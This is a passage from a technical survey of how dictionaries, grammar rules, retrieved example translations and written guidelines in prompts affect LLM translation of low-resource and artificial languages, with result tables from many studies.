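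The experiments measured different things, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those for Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues' prompts covered different amounts of vocabulary, and chrF++ gives a lot of credit for the right words even when their endings are wrong. Marmonier and colleagues gave the model every word it needed and marked a translation wrong if it had one wrong ending. Most of the words they tested also did not appear in the grammar's example sentences, so the model had to apply a rule instead of copying a form. Explanations may therefore help with a few simple rules when the words are already known, but this may have little effect on overall translation quality when the prompt contains a large grammar book.

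Marmonier and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions for languages based on French. With grammar passages in the prompt, accuracy when translating into these languages rose to between 76% and 98%. For languages based on Latin, which were left out of the training, it stayed between 0% and 3%. The training had made the model much better at applying French rules in an altered form, but not at learning a new grammar from the passages in the prompt.

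### When the dictionary gets long

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) used only artificial languages, which they generated in pairs from formal grammars. Each grammar rule gives a word or phrase in one language and its counterpart in the other. For example, one rule might place the verb before the object in the source language and after it in the target, and another might pair the made-up word *rutsal* with *bodnodfuwtad*. Each source word has one correct translation, so a program can check the output exactly.

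The prompt contained the complete grammar and one sentence to translate, but no example translations. Accuracy fell as the grammar grew:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5: sentence correct | GPT-5: right words in any order | GPT-5: chrF++ | GPT-5-mini: sentence correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 99.2 | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 84.2% | 97.0 | 8.3% |
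| 8,037 | 48.7% | 55.8% | 90.9 | 1.3% |

GPT-5 could translate from rules alone when there were few of them, which Petty and colleagues present as evidence against the stronger reading of the Kalamang results. But a usable dictionary of a human language has thousands of entries, and at that size GPT-5 got only half the sentences right. Even that figure is uncertain, because in another experiment with nearly the same settings, its accuracy with 8,026 rules was 21%.

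Accuracy also fell with sentence length. GPT-5 correctly translated 95% of sentences of five or six words, 75% of those with about 20 words and 73% of those with about 37. Longer sentences may simply offer more chances to make a mistake, without being harder per word. A constant error rate of about 1% per word would reduce accuracy from 95% to about 71% over the same range.

#### Wrong, untranslated and invented words

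GPT-5's most common errors were these:

- **Wrong words:** the model used a real word of the target language, but not the right one, as if it had translated "cat" with the French word for "dog".
- **Untranslated words:** it copied a word from the source.
- **Omissions:** it left a word out.

Invented words, which belonged to neither language, were common mainly in tests with other scripts, where GPT-5 also mixed in characters from the wrong alphabet. When the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, it got no sentences right, even with a grammar of only 46 rules, although it got 99.6% right with a grammar of that size in plain Hebrew letters. The failure may partly reflect how computers encode the marks, since an exact comparison would reject a word that looks right but has its marks stored in a different order.

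When the grammar had 837 rules, almost half of the incorrect sentences had all the right words in the wrong order. With 8,037 rules, only about one in seven did, and the rest had at least one wrong, missing or extra word. Most rules in a large grammar seem to be word pairs, so the model was mainly failing to use the right entry from a very long list.

These wrong words are substitution errors, but they can't have the same cause as "mint" in place of a rare herb, because ordinary text doesn't make *bodnodfuwtad* more likely than any other made-up word. The earlier glossary calculation assumed that the model would use the correct entry once it was in the prompt, but with thousands of entries the model may not.

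A prompt can include only the dictionary entries for words in the sentence, but if the search misses an inflected form, the prompt will lack the entry for that word. Nielsen and colleagues got better results with a whole lexicon of about 4,000 entries than with only the entries their text search had found. Their model was editing a draft in a real language, so it had other clues to the meaning. The better choice probably depends on how reliably the program can match inflected words and how well the model handles long prompts.

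Word order caused little trouble in these experiments, but verb endings did. When neither language marked its verbs for person and number, GPT-5-mini translated 87% of the longest sentences correctly. When only the target language marked them, it translated 17% correctly. Real languages also have ambiguous words and many other complications, so Petty and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well these models can apply a grammar.

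The table also shows that overlap scores can be misleading. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 had a chrF++ score of 91, but more than half its sentences contained an error.

### Errors that remain

Court and Elsner marked the errors in their Spanish translations by type. The counts below are for the same 50 Quechua sentences, with an ordinary request and with dictionary entries and a word-by-word analysis added to it:

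| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with dictionary | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence wholly or mostly mistranslated | 45 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong subject, tense or mood | 0 | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Ungrammatical, incoherent or awkward Spanish | 0 | 14 | 3 | 13 |

For GPT-3.5, the dictionary removed most of the detached and nearly detached translations. These translations were usually in fluent Spanish, with no sign that they were wrong. Some relied on stereotypes, adding traditional medicine or *chicha*, an Andean drink, to sentences that mentioned neither.

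The dictionary did not cause all 24 errors of subject, tense and mood. Court and Elsner counted these errors only in sentences that GPT-3.5 had not mistranslated outright, and it produced very few such sentences without the dictionary. Many sentences had in effect moved from total to partial failure. The Spanish also became clumsier with the dictionary, which may have helped readers by giving them some reason to doubt the translation.

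GPT-4o could already translate some Quechua, and the dictionary did not make its translations more accurate overall. Their BLEURT score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, but human quality ratings fell much less, from 108 to 102 out of 150, so BLEURT probably exaggerated the damage. Newer models may translate Quechua better unaided and need a dictionary even less, but this will not be true of languages with hardly any training text.

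#### The wrong sense

Dictionary entries often give several meanings, and a model can choose one that doesn't fit. In Quechua, *miski* can mean "sweet" or "delicious", and *lawa* means "soup". When the words appeared together, the models sometimes translated *lawa* as a sweet pudding, honey or candy. They apparently took *miski* to mean "sweet" and changed the meaning of *lawa* to fit. The same influence of nearby words leads a model to invent a common plant in a herbal, but here the prompt may contain the correct meaning.

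A longer entry doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Listing every sense makes the prompt more likely to include the right one, but also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. Background information can help, as can common phrases, which show which sense goes with which neighbouring words.

#### The wrong relation between words

A model can choose the right sense of every word and still get the relations between the words wrong. One of the Kalamang sentences begins *bal se sorat na*, "the dog ate the fish". A dictionary gives "dog", "fish" and "eat", and the ending *-at* shows that the fish is being eaten. A model that ignored the ending would probably still get this sentence right, because dogs eat fish more often than the reverse. If a giant fish ate a dog in a folk tale, the same model could easily reverse the roles, and the translation would still read well.

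To avoid such errors using a list of grammar rules, the model has to work out which rule applies to which words. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models did better when given an analysis of each sentence. They used Xibe, a close relative of Manchu spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. Linguists had already annotated sentences in both languages to show how the words depend on one another.

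A program used these annotations to write a step-by-step guide for each sentence. It started with the smallest groups of words and combined them into larger ones, stating at each step how the words were related and which grammar rules applied. It left blanks for the meanings of words and phrases, which the model had to fill in before writing the final translation. The comparison prompt had the same dictionary entries and grammar rules, but only as a list.

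Pei and colleagues also tried to teach models to write the analysis themselves, first by training them on completed guides and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded output that was closer to the reference. Another language model judged how well each translation preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Method | Xibe | Chintang |
|---|---|---|
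| Word-by-word replacement, no language model | 34.0 | 35.2 |
| Dictionary and list of rules | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| Dictionary and step-by-step guide | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Trained to write the analysis itself | 35.7 | 26.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 25.6 |

For Chintang, replacing each word with its first dictionary meaning scored higher than giving Qwen3-8B the dictionary and a list of rules. The word-by-word output must have been very hard to read, but it added no content. A model that turns the same words into a fluent sentence can lose or change some of their meaning.

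The supplied guide helped much more than any of the training. It showed how the words in that particular sentence were related, which a dictionary does not, and this probably explains much of the improvement. Pei and colleagues, however, describe the guide as the same grammatical information in a better order. The score of Gemma-4-31B, the largest model they tested, also rose, from 43.2 to 65.1 for Chintang and from 59.7 to 63.3 for Xibe.

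During training, the models quickly learned to imitate the format of the guides, but afterward they still often misread the structure of the sentence, connected the wrong words or chose the wrong sense. Each mistake then carried over into the later steps and the translation. The guides also depended on annotations by linguists, which most languages with little text don't have. Pei and colleagues had too little computing power to train their two largest models this way, so a stronger model might still learn to write a reliable analysis by itself.

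## Example translations in the prompt

An example translation pairs a source sentence with its translation. It can show the model both what a word means and how it is used in a sentence, while a dictionary entry usually gives only the meaning. It also shows the model what kind of output the user wants. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of these examples, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds or thousands.

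### What an example can show

Examples can help a model in three ways:

- **Task and language:** they show that the user wants a translation, and in which language and script.
- **Style:** they show how formal the translation should be and which standard phrases it should use.
- **Vocabulary:** they show how to translate words that also occur in the new sentence.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation*, illustrate this with a German question about a poultry vaccine, "Welche Risiken sind mit Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG verbunden?" The word *verbunden* can mean "connected" or "associated". The table adds a sentence about the weather to two of their examples:

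| Example in the prompt | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Das Wetter ist heute schön" → "The weather is nice today" | Translate into English |
| "Wie wirkt Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG?" → "How does Poulvac FluFend H5N3 RG work?" | Also: write a short, plain question and keep the product name |
| "Welche Risiken sind mit Luminity verbunden?" → "What risks are associated with Luminity?" | Also: *Risiken* means "risks", and *verbunden* here means "associated" |

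Random examples can show the task, and random examples from similar texts can also show the style. They rarely supply vocabulary, because a random sentence seldom contains the difficult word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 translated sentences and the word occurs in two of them:

| Random examples in the prompt | Chance that at least one contains the word |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 250 | 44% |
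| 1,000 | 100% |

Retrieval avoids this problem by comparing the new sentence with the source side of every pair in the collection and putting the most similar pairs in the prompt. Some programs use BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Others use sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Still others compare short sequences of characters, which helps with languages whose words change form. For instance, BM25 counts the Udmurt words *oshtolez'* and *oshtoleze* as different words, but they share six of their seven three-character sequences.

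### Which failures examples repair

A few random examples are often enough to make a model start translating. In *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024) tried six wordings of an English-to-French prompt with BLOOM 7B1, an open multilingual model. Without examples, the BLEU score ranged from 2.6 to 41.7 across the six wordings. With five random examples, it ranged from 46.4 to 47.0.

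One example can also correct the script a model writes in. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate into Moroccan Tamazight and compared its output with references in the Tifinagh alphabet. Without examples, the model wrote Tamazight in Latin letters. One random example made it switch to Tifinagh and raised the chrF++ score by 24.6 points, while the next 999 examples added only 11.0. Evidently the model could already produce some Tamazight, and the first example mainly showed it which alphabet to use.

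When the model lacks the words, the choice of examples matters more. Zebaze and colleagues compared ten random examples with ten similar ones, chosen by sentence embeddings from 997 professionally translated sentences. They scored the output with a version of COMET that gives zero to empty translations and to those in the wrong language:

| From English into | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, similar | Gemma 7B, random | Gemma 7B, similar |
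|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| German | 85.5 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Swahili | 33.8 | 43.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Wolof | 36.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 48.3 |

Similar examples made almost no difference for French and German, or for Swahili with Gemma, which already translated it fairly well. They helped a lot where the model translated badly. Vocabulary accounts for only part of that gain, because Zebaze and colleagues found that similar examples also made models more likely to write in Wolof at all and less likely to get stuck repeating phrases in Swahili. COMET scores are unreliable for Wolof because the metric's underlying language model does not cover it.

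A few examples in the prompt can make a translation look plausible while it is still wrong. Lu and colleagues asked a native speaker of Oro, a Nigerian language, to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence about oil flowing into a tank. The translations made with one and ten examples each scored 0 out of 100. The translation became adequate only with 100 examples or more, and the one made with 250 scored 60. Lu and colleagues describe the early output as fluent-looking text that imitates Oro spelling. The version made with one example appears to be Igbo, a much larger Nigerian language, and the version made with ten still contained English words such as "valves" and "pad". This is only one sentence, but it shows why someone who can't read the target language shouldn't trust a few-shot translation just because it looks plausible.

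### Four examples or eight

*A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (Parshakov, 2026) tested retrieved examples on newer models. Komi-Yazva is an endangered Uralic language spoken in the Perm region of Russia. The corpus has 457 short sentences with Russian translations, taken from 74 stories in a 1961 book on the dialect.

Sentences from one story often share names and phrases. If the examples came from the same story as the test sentence, they might contain part of the answer. Parshakov therefore divided the stories into five groups and, for each test sentence, retrieved examples only from the other four groups, by comparing sequences of three to five characters. Ten models translated every sentence with no examples, four and eight:

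| Examples | chrF | BLEU | Usable outputs, of 457 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 443 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 12.8 | 454 |
| 8 | 33.0 | 13.2 | 454 |

Almost all the improvement came from the first four examples, and its size differed a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the best without examples, rose from 45.0 to 50.3 chrF with four, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 29.2 to 44.1 and GPT-5.4 from 16.4 to 32.5.

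Parshakov did not test random examples, so the study can't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of showing the task. However, Grok 4.20 produced about 117 unusable outputs without examples, such as copies of the source or text that wasn't Russian, and only about three with four examples. Part of its improvement must therefore have come from being shown the task. Claude had almost no unusable outputs without examples, so most of its gain probably came from words and word forms in the examples.

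Keeping the stories apart makes the test fairer, but they all come from one book and share its dialect, spelling and subject matter. Examples from this book would probably help less with something like a medical leaflet in Komi-Yazva.

### Hundreds of examples

Parshakov concludes that the benefit of more examples runs out quickly. Lu and colleagues, who tested up to 1,000 examples, conclude that many-shot prompting works well. They translated from English into ten languages with little training text, using a collection of 1,012 translated sentences. These are the average chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

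| Examples | Random | Retrieved with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Going from 5 to 50 retrieved examples added 3.6 points, or about 1.1 for each doubling. In Komi-Yazva, a single doubling from four to eight added 1.3 points. Each doubling seems to add roughly the same small amount, up to a point, so four extra examples help a prompt that has only four but make little difference to one that has 250.

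Retrieval can make the prompt much shorter, since 50 retrieved examples worked as well as 250 random ones. Its advantage had to disappear at 1,000 examples, because both methods then used nearly the whole collection. With a collection of 100,000 sentences, retrieving 1,000 might still work much better than picking 1,000 at random.

The gains behind these averages varied widely by language. Increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 1,000 added 2.0 points for some languages and up to 18.1 for others. Gains were also much smaller for translation into English, which the model can already write.

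The type of text the examples come from also matters. For seven of the languages, Lu and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia examples with retrieved Bible verses but still tested on Wikipedia. The verses helped less than the Wikipedia examples in every language, and adding more of them often brought no improvement or made the translations worse. They were more useful for Efik and Ibibio than for the other languages. Scripture contains few of the words used in modern encyclopedia articles, and its style doesn't suit them.

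#### Examples and dictionaries together

For Efik and Anaang, Lu and colleagues also added dictionary entries to prompts with 25 retrieved examples. This changed chrF++ scores by between -0.41 and +0.55. Prompts with 50 examples and no dictionary entries scored higher than those with 25 examples and dictionary entries in all four tests.

This result may be compatible with the Manchu study, where dictionary entries produced most of the improvement. The Manchu prompts received the entries before any examples, so the improvement attributed to the entries included words that examples might also have supplied. The Efik and Anaang dictionaries were also small and incomplete. Lu and colleagues don't regard their result as evidence against dictionaries in general, and a good dictionary is still the better source for a word that isn't in any of the available examples.

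#### Filling the prompt

In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) gave two models of about eight billion parameters each prompts with up to a million tokens of examples in Javanese and Sundanese. Most of the improvement came by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. As the prompts approached the models' maximum length, scores dropped, in some cases below those with no examples, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, began to produce much longer outputs. Larger models may handle long prompts better, and the study did not retrieve these examples for each sentence.

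Salim and colleagues also tried instructions and answers written in Javanese, with no translations. These raised Qwen's chrF++ score for Javanese to English from 40.0 to 43.3, almost as much as translated pairs did (43.9). For English to Javanese, they raised it only from 29.7 to 30.2, compared with 32.5 for translated pairs. Some of the benefit of a long prompt therefore comes from including text in the language, but translated pairs seem to matter more when the model translates into it.

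### Examples compared with term lists

People who translate specialist texts often have a list of approved terms, a collection of past translations or both. Li and colleagues compared the two on German-to-English legal texts, medical texts and translations of the Koran. They had a language model extract the term list from the same collection that supplied the examples, so that both contained similar information. A program then added either three similar examples or every listed term that occurred in the sentence. In two other conditions, the model invented its own examples or terms before translating. The scores are from COMET:

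| In the prompt | Law: Gemma-2 27B | Law: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Medical: Gemma | Medical: Gemini | Koran: Gemma | Koran: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Retrieved terms | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Retrieved examples | 88.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| Invented terms | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Invented examples | 86.0 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |

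Retrieved examples clearly worked best for law and medicine. Nothing helped Gemini much on the Koran, and retrieved terms lowered its score, probably because many of the German terms have several equally good English translations.

To find out why examples did better, Li and colleagues tested the terms and the sentences around them separately. One prompt contained only the term pairs from the three examples. The other contained the examples with the terms blanked out, as in "What [] are associated with []?" For legal texts, the term pairs raised Gemini's score by 0.8 points, the blanked sentences by 2.0 and the full examples by 2.9. For medical texts, the figures were 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. Li and colleagues conclude that examples mainly teach the model the style of a particular publisher.

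That conclusion is probably right for these texts, but "style" here means everything except terminology. The blanked sentence about risks still shows that *verbunden* should become "associated", a word the new sentence needs. COMET also compares each translation with a reference from the same publisher, so a model can score higher by copying the publisher's phrasing without making fewer errors of meaning.

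The result also leaves open whether term lists would help with other texts. Gemini already translated most of the German legal and medical terms correctly without a list, so adding one could make little difference. The models often got Galen's plants and minerals wrong, so a good list of those terms could matter far more than the style of earlier translations.

When Gemini invented example translations without first seeing any real samples, its score on medical texts fell from 88.2 to 83.8, below its score with no help. When it saw a few real medical samples first, the invented examples helped, but putting those samples directly in the translation prompt worked just as well (89.1 against 88.8). A user without a large collection of translations can therefore choose a few good ones from similar texts and reuse them for every sentence.

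### When an example ruins a good translation

Examples can also cause hallucinations. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found cases of this in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on translation. But five random examples often fixed output in the wrong language. The smaller model left "May I take your order number please?" in English instead of translating it into German, but wrote German when given examples.

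In other cases, the model hallucinated only when the prompt included examples. Without them, it gave a reasonable Portuguese translation of an English sentence about racist abuse of Chinese and other Asian people in Britain and the United States. With them, it wrote that schools in Turkmenistan had extended their holidays.

Alves and colleagues counted a case as a hallucination if the translation scored above 30 BLEU without examples and below 3 with them. They compared models that had seen only plain translation requests during the extra training with models whose training prompts contained between zero and five examples:

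| Test texts | Trained without examples: 7B | Trained without examples: 13B | Trained with examples: 7B | Trained with examples: 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (Flores) | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Medical | 1.09% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Law | 2.70% | 0.48% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| COVID-19 | 0.60% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Customer chat | 1.80% | 0.51% | 0.23% | 0.00% |

Most of the problem seems to have come from the extra training. A model trained only on plain requests was used to prompts with one sentence to translate, so it handled a prompt with six source sentences poorly. Including examples in the training removed nearly all the cases and let the models benefit from examples again.

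The count leaves out cases where examples rescued a hopeless translation, so it doesn't show whether examples caused more hallucinations than they prevented. It also misses errors that affect only a few words. Suppose a model copied the drug name from the example about Luminity and wrote "What risks are associated with Luminity?" for the question about the poultry vaccine. The translation would be about the wrong product but would still score about 42 BLEU, far above the threshold of 3. Retrieval may make such substitutions more likely because it picks examples that differ from the new sentence in only a few words.

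### Copying from an example

Alves and colleagues noticed that the models trained without examples often copied part of the prompt. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) studied how this happens inside models. They traced how much information flows from each token of the prompt, through the model's layers, to each token of the translation. They then added up the tokens' contributions to get the totals for each example, the source sentence and the translation so far.

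Researchers gave five example translations to Llama 2 and to several versions of Tower, a model built from Llama 2 for translation. Earlier examples generally contributed more to the output than later ones. In models not trained on translated pairs, the first example contributed most in over 95% of translations, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference. The source side of each example contributed more than its translation. When the last example was the test sentence itself with its correct translation, the first example lost much of its advantage, but it often still contributed most in the models not trained on translated pairs.

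A large contribution to the output doesn't necessarily have a large effect on quality. Lu and colleagues changed the order of the examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash and found negligible differences in its scores. Measuring contributions is more useful for detecting when a model copies an example. In one German-to-English case, Tower reproduced the translation of the first example word for word. The sentence being translated contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example, and its contribution shrank as the output went on. Llama 2 translated the same sentence correctly, and the contributions to its output followed the usual pattern.

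Zaranis and colleagues then tested whether a low contribution from the source could identify detached hallucinations, as labelled by another language model. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 97.3 for Tower translating from German and 88.7 for Tower translating into Russian, but only 52.3 for Llama 2 translating into Russian. Tower's hallucinations, unlike Llama 2's, were usually copies of examples, so the signal works for copying but not for hallucination in general. The two high scores are based on only 11 and 10 hallucinations, about 1% of the translations.

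Users of commercial models can't measure these contributions, but they can check for copying fairly easily because the copied words are in the prompt. A program can flag any name or number that appears in both the translation and an example but has no counterpart in the source.

### Whether current models still do this

The Komi-Yazva results suggest that adding examples to the prompt now rarely stops a model from translating. With examples, the number of unusable outputs fell or stayed very low for nearly every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception, with about 16 unusable outputs without examples, 26 with four and 21 with eight.

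Parshakov's results for translation edit rate (TER) are less reassuring. TER is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length, so lower is better. With eight examples instead of four, TER improved for five models and got worse for the other five. It rose from 83 to 104 for GPT-5.4 and from 137 to 221 for DeepSeek V3.1, although their chrF scores barely changed.

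At least for DeepSeek, a few very long outputs seem a likelier cause than the additional local edits Parshakov suggests. The Russian references total only about 2,700 words, so GPT-5.4's increase corresponds to roughly 550 extra edits, and a handful of outputs that reached the 512-token limit could account for it. These outputs would have passed the checks, which accepted everything DeepSeek wrote. They might contain repetition or invented material, but the scores alone can't show this.

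Better scores with examples also don't guarantee fewer hallucinations. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators typically found hallucinations in 15% to 17% of translations between Bangla and Sylheti, with or without examples. Neither Parshakov nor Lu and colleagues checked, sentence by sentence, whether examples had turned a good translation into a bad one. It is therefore unclear how often a leading model of 2026 makes the error that Alves and colleagues found, or the subtler error of copying a name from a similar example.

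## Written guidelines and permission to mark doubt

A prompt can also contain written rules. Some rules add knowledge, such as how a dialect forms the future tense. Others add none and only govern what the model does when it lacks knowledge, such as keeping an unfamiliar plant name in the original language. People often mix both in one list of guidelines, although they affect different errors:

| Rule | Knowledge it adds | Error it could prevent | Possible cost |
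|---|---|---|---|
| "I will do" is *mui khormu* in Sylheti | A pronoun and a verb form | Standard Bangla in place of Sylheti | Little, if the rule is correct |
| Keep names as the source spells them | None | "Beautiful Pichai" | *Londres* stays *Londres* in English |
| Add nothing | None | A place from nowhere | "NSW" goes unexplained |
| Transliterate a term you do not know | None | Mint in place of a rare plant | A word the reader can't understand |
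| Put a question mark after a doubtful passage | None | None, but it warns the reader | Clutter and false alarms |

In the herbal example, mint had a weight of 0.30 and the correct plant 0.06. A rule about unknown terms changes neither weight, but it raises the weight of a third option, keeping the original name. If that weight is 0.50, the model keeps the name and the reader can look it up. In a cookery book where the source evidence favors mint by 10 to 1, mint has a weight of 3.0 and the model still translates it. But if the surrounding sentence in the herbal raised the weight of mint to 0.60, the model would write "mint" despite the rule, so the rule works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

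### Guidelines for Sylheti

Sylheti has about 11 million speakers and is closely related to Bangla, also called Bengali. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote a guideline prompt for translating between the two. It contained:

- **Grammar:** Sylheti pronouns and question words, verb endings for the present, past and future, forms for negation, commands and the passive, and an instruction to keep the verb at the end.
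- **Vocabulary:** word pairs from a dictionary, such as the Sylheti for "money" and "friend".
- **Style:** an instruction to write natural spoken Sylheti and not literal Bangla.

Nearly all of the prompt was background knowledge. It had no instructions for handling words missing from the lists or for marking doubt. Prama and colleagues call the last part an authenticity check, but in the printed prompt it is only a request for natural speech, with no separate step in which the model reviews its translation.

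They compared these guidelines with a bare request, a prompt with a few examples, and a prompt that had the model list keywords, topics and a related sentence before translating. They tested five models: Grok 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and a fifth, which the paper gives as Gemini 2.5 Flash in some places and GPT-4.1-mini in others. Annotators then checked translations of 200 sentences in each direction for hallucinated or "semantically inconsistent" content. The chrF scores below come from 375 sentences and are averages over the five models:

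| Prompt | Hallucination rate | chrF into Sylheti | chrF into Bangla | MQM penalty into Sylheti | MQM penalty into Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Typically 15–17% | 38.5 | 48.9 | 2.54 | 3.02 |
| Examples | Typically 15–17% | 34.4 | 48.5 | 2.41 | 2.87 |
| Keywords and topics first | Typically 15–17% | 37.1 | 48.1 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Guidelines | 12.6–13.8% | 42.0 | 51.8 | 1.62 | 1.93 |

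The guidelines did best on every measure. One very low score from DeepSeek, 14.5, explains most of the poor average for examples into Sylheti.

#### Whether the difference is reliable

The fall in hallucinations is small, and Prama and colleagues report no significance test. If a model's rate fell from 16% to 13% on 200 sentences, it would have hallucinated in 26 translations instead of 32. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time.

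The evidence is stronger across all the models, because each had its lowest hallucination rate with the guidelines. If we pool five models and both directions, the same fall means 260 hallucinations instead of 320 in 2,000 translations, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats five translations of one sentence as independent, so it overstates the certainty. The published rates must also combine several models or annotators, because 12.6% can't be a share of 200 or even 400 translations, but it is unclear which they combine.

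The guidelines probably reduced the number of errors the annotators counted, perhaps by a fifth, but it is less certain that most of those errors were invented content. In their sample translations, Prama and colleagues mark "errors or hallucinated terms" in a single colour, and many of the coloured words are standard Bangla where Sylheti has its own word. Using the Bangla word for "girl" in a Sylheti sentence, for example, is a mistake but not invented content.

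The MQM results also suggest that much of the improvement was in style. Compared with the bare request, the total penalty fell by 36% in both translation directions. The penalty for mistranslations fell by only 13%, from 670 to 580, and that for omissions fell from 220 to 200. If these figures come from the same annotations, awkward phrasing and other faults must account for much of the rest of the drop.

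#### Which part of the prompt helped

Prama and colleagues did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so the study can't show which one caused the improvement. The request for natural speech is an unlikely cause, because the bare request was also for "natural and fluent Sylheti". The word pairs are the most likely cause, given how much dictionary entries helped with Manchu.

The dictionary also suited the test unusually well. The 375 test sentences came from a larger collection, and Prama and colleagues built the dictionary partly from the other 2,125 sentences in it. A dictionary from a different source would probably cover fewer of the words in the test. The paper gives the size of its own dictionary as 2,260 entries in some places and 3,106 in another.

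Some of the grammar rules may have had no effect. One rule in the prompt changes "my" from *amar* to *mor*, but the study's own reference translations keep *amar*, and so do the printed translations that Llama 4 made with the guidelines. Llama 4 seems to have matched the reference more closely in those sentences because it didn't follow the rule.

### Whether models follow the rules

A correct rule helps only if the model follows it. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on translation tasks with extra requirements, such as using a glossary, writing in a particular register or keeping the structure of a web page intact. The benchmark covers seven languages and has 4,506 items with one requirement and 2,838 with several. Glossaries and structured formats were the hardest. Model size affected rule-following more than translation quality, so a small model may translate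 fairly well but still ignore a glossary. A model's rank on general tests of instruction following also poorly predicted how well it followed rules in translation.

Guidelines can make a translation worse. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested them on social media posts and similar informal text, where translators have to decide how to handle slang, misspellings and swearing. With guidelines in the prompt, the COMET score of Llama-3.1-8B generally fell, by up to six points on one collection of tweets. The model also refused to translate more often, up to 8% of the time on two of the collections, probably because all the guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity.

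Tower-7B, a model specialised for translation, gained at most 0.6 COMET points from the guidelines, and the wording of its translations hardly changed, so it seems mostly not to have followed them. Both models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones would probably follow such rules better. It is still worth translating a few passages with and without a rule to see whether the rule changes the output.

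### Prompts that leave no room for doubt

Many prompts prevent a model from flagging doubt about an unfamiliar term, which would be the most useful response. Zainaldin and colleagues told the models to preserve "technical terminology and scholarly precision" in Galen and to write clear, readable English. Their prompt ended with "Provide only the English translation, no explanations." A model that noted scholars' disagreement about *chalkanthos*, for example, would have broken that last rule.

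The rule "Preserve technical terminology" is also ambiguous. It could mean finding the exact English term or keeping the Greek one. The models sometimes kept the Greek, but a reader who sees only *elelisphakos* doesn't learn that the recipe calls for sage.

The translation prompt in *SAGE*, a 2026 paper on ancient Chinese documents, contains a similar conflict. It forbids the model to fabricate information and asks for caution where characters are missing, but it also asks the model to add omitted subjects and objects "when necessary". Classical Chinese often leaves out the subject, so the model may have to guess who did something. If it names the wrong official, it has invented a claim while trying to follow the instructions. The prompt also asks for only the translation, so the reader won't know that the subject was a guess.

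For Galen, Zainaldin and colleagues suggest telling the model to transliterate technical terms of uncertain meaning and add its best guess in brackets, as expert translators already do. The result might be "*elelisphakos* [sage?]". They did not test this, but a small calculation shows why it could help. Suppose annotators deduct 25 points for a wrong drug name that looks certain, 5 for a wrong guess in brackets and 1 for a correct guess in brackets, because it is a little clumsy. If the guess has probability p of being right, the average losses are:

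- without brackets: 25 × (1 − p)
- with brackets: p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

At p = 0.5, an unmarked guess loses 12.5 points on average and a marked one loses 3. Marking is better unless the guess is more than about 95% likely to be right. These penalties are assumptions, and a publisher who wanted a clean text might choose others.

The benefit would also shrink if the model marked too much. More than 40% of the words in Galen's two hardest passages are rare, and a translation with brackets around all of them would be very hard to read. If the model marked only a few, it would have to pick the right ones.

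### Permission to decline

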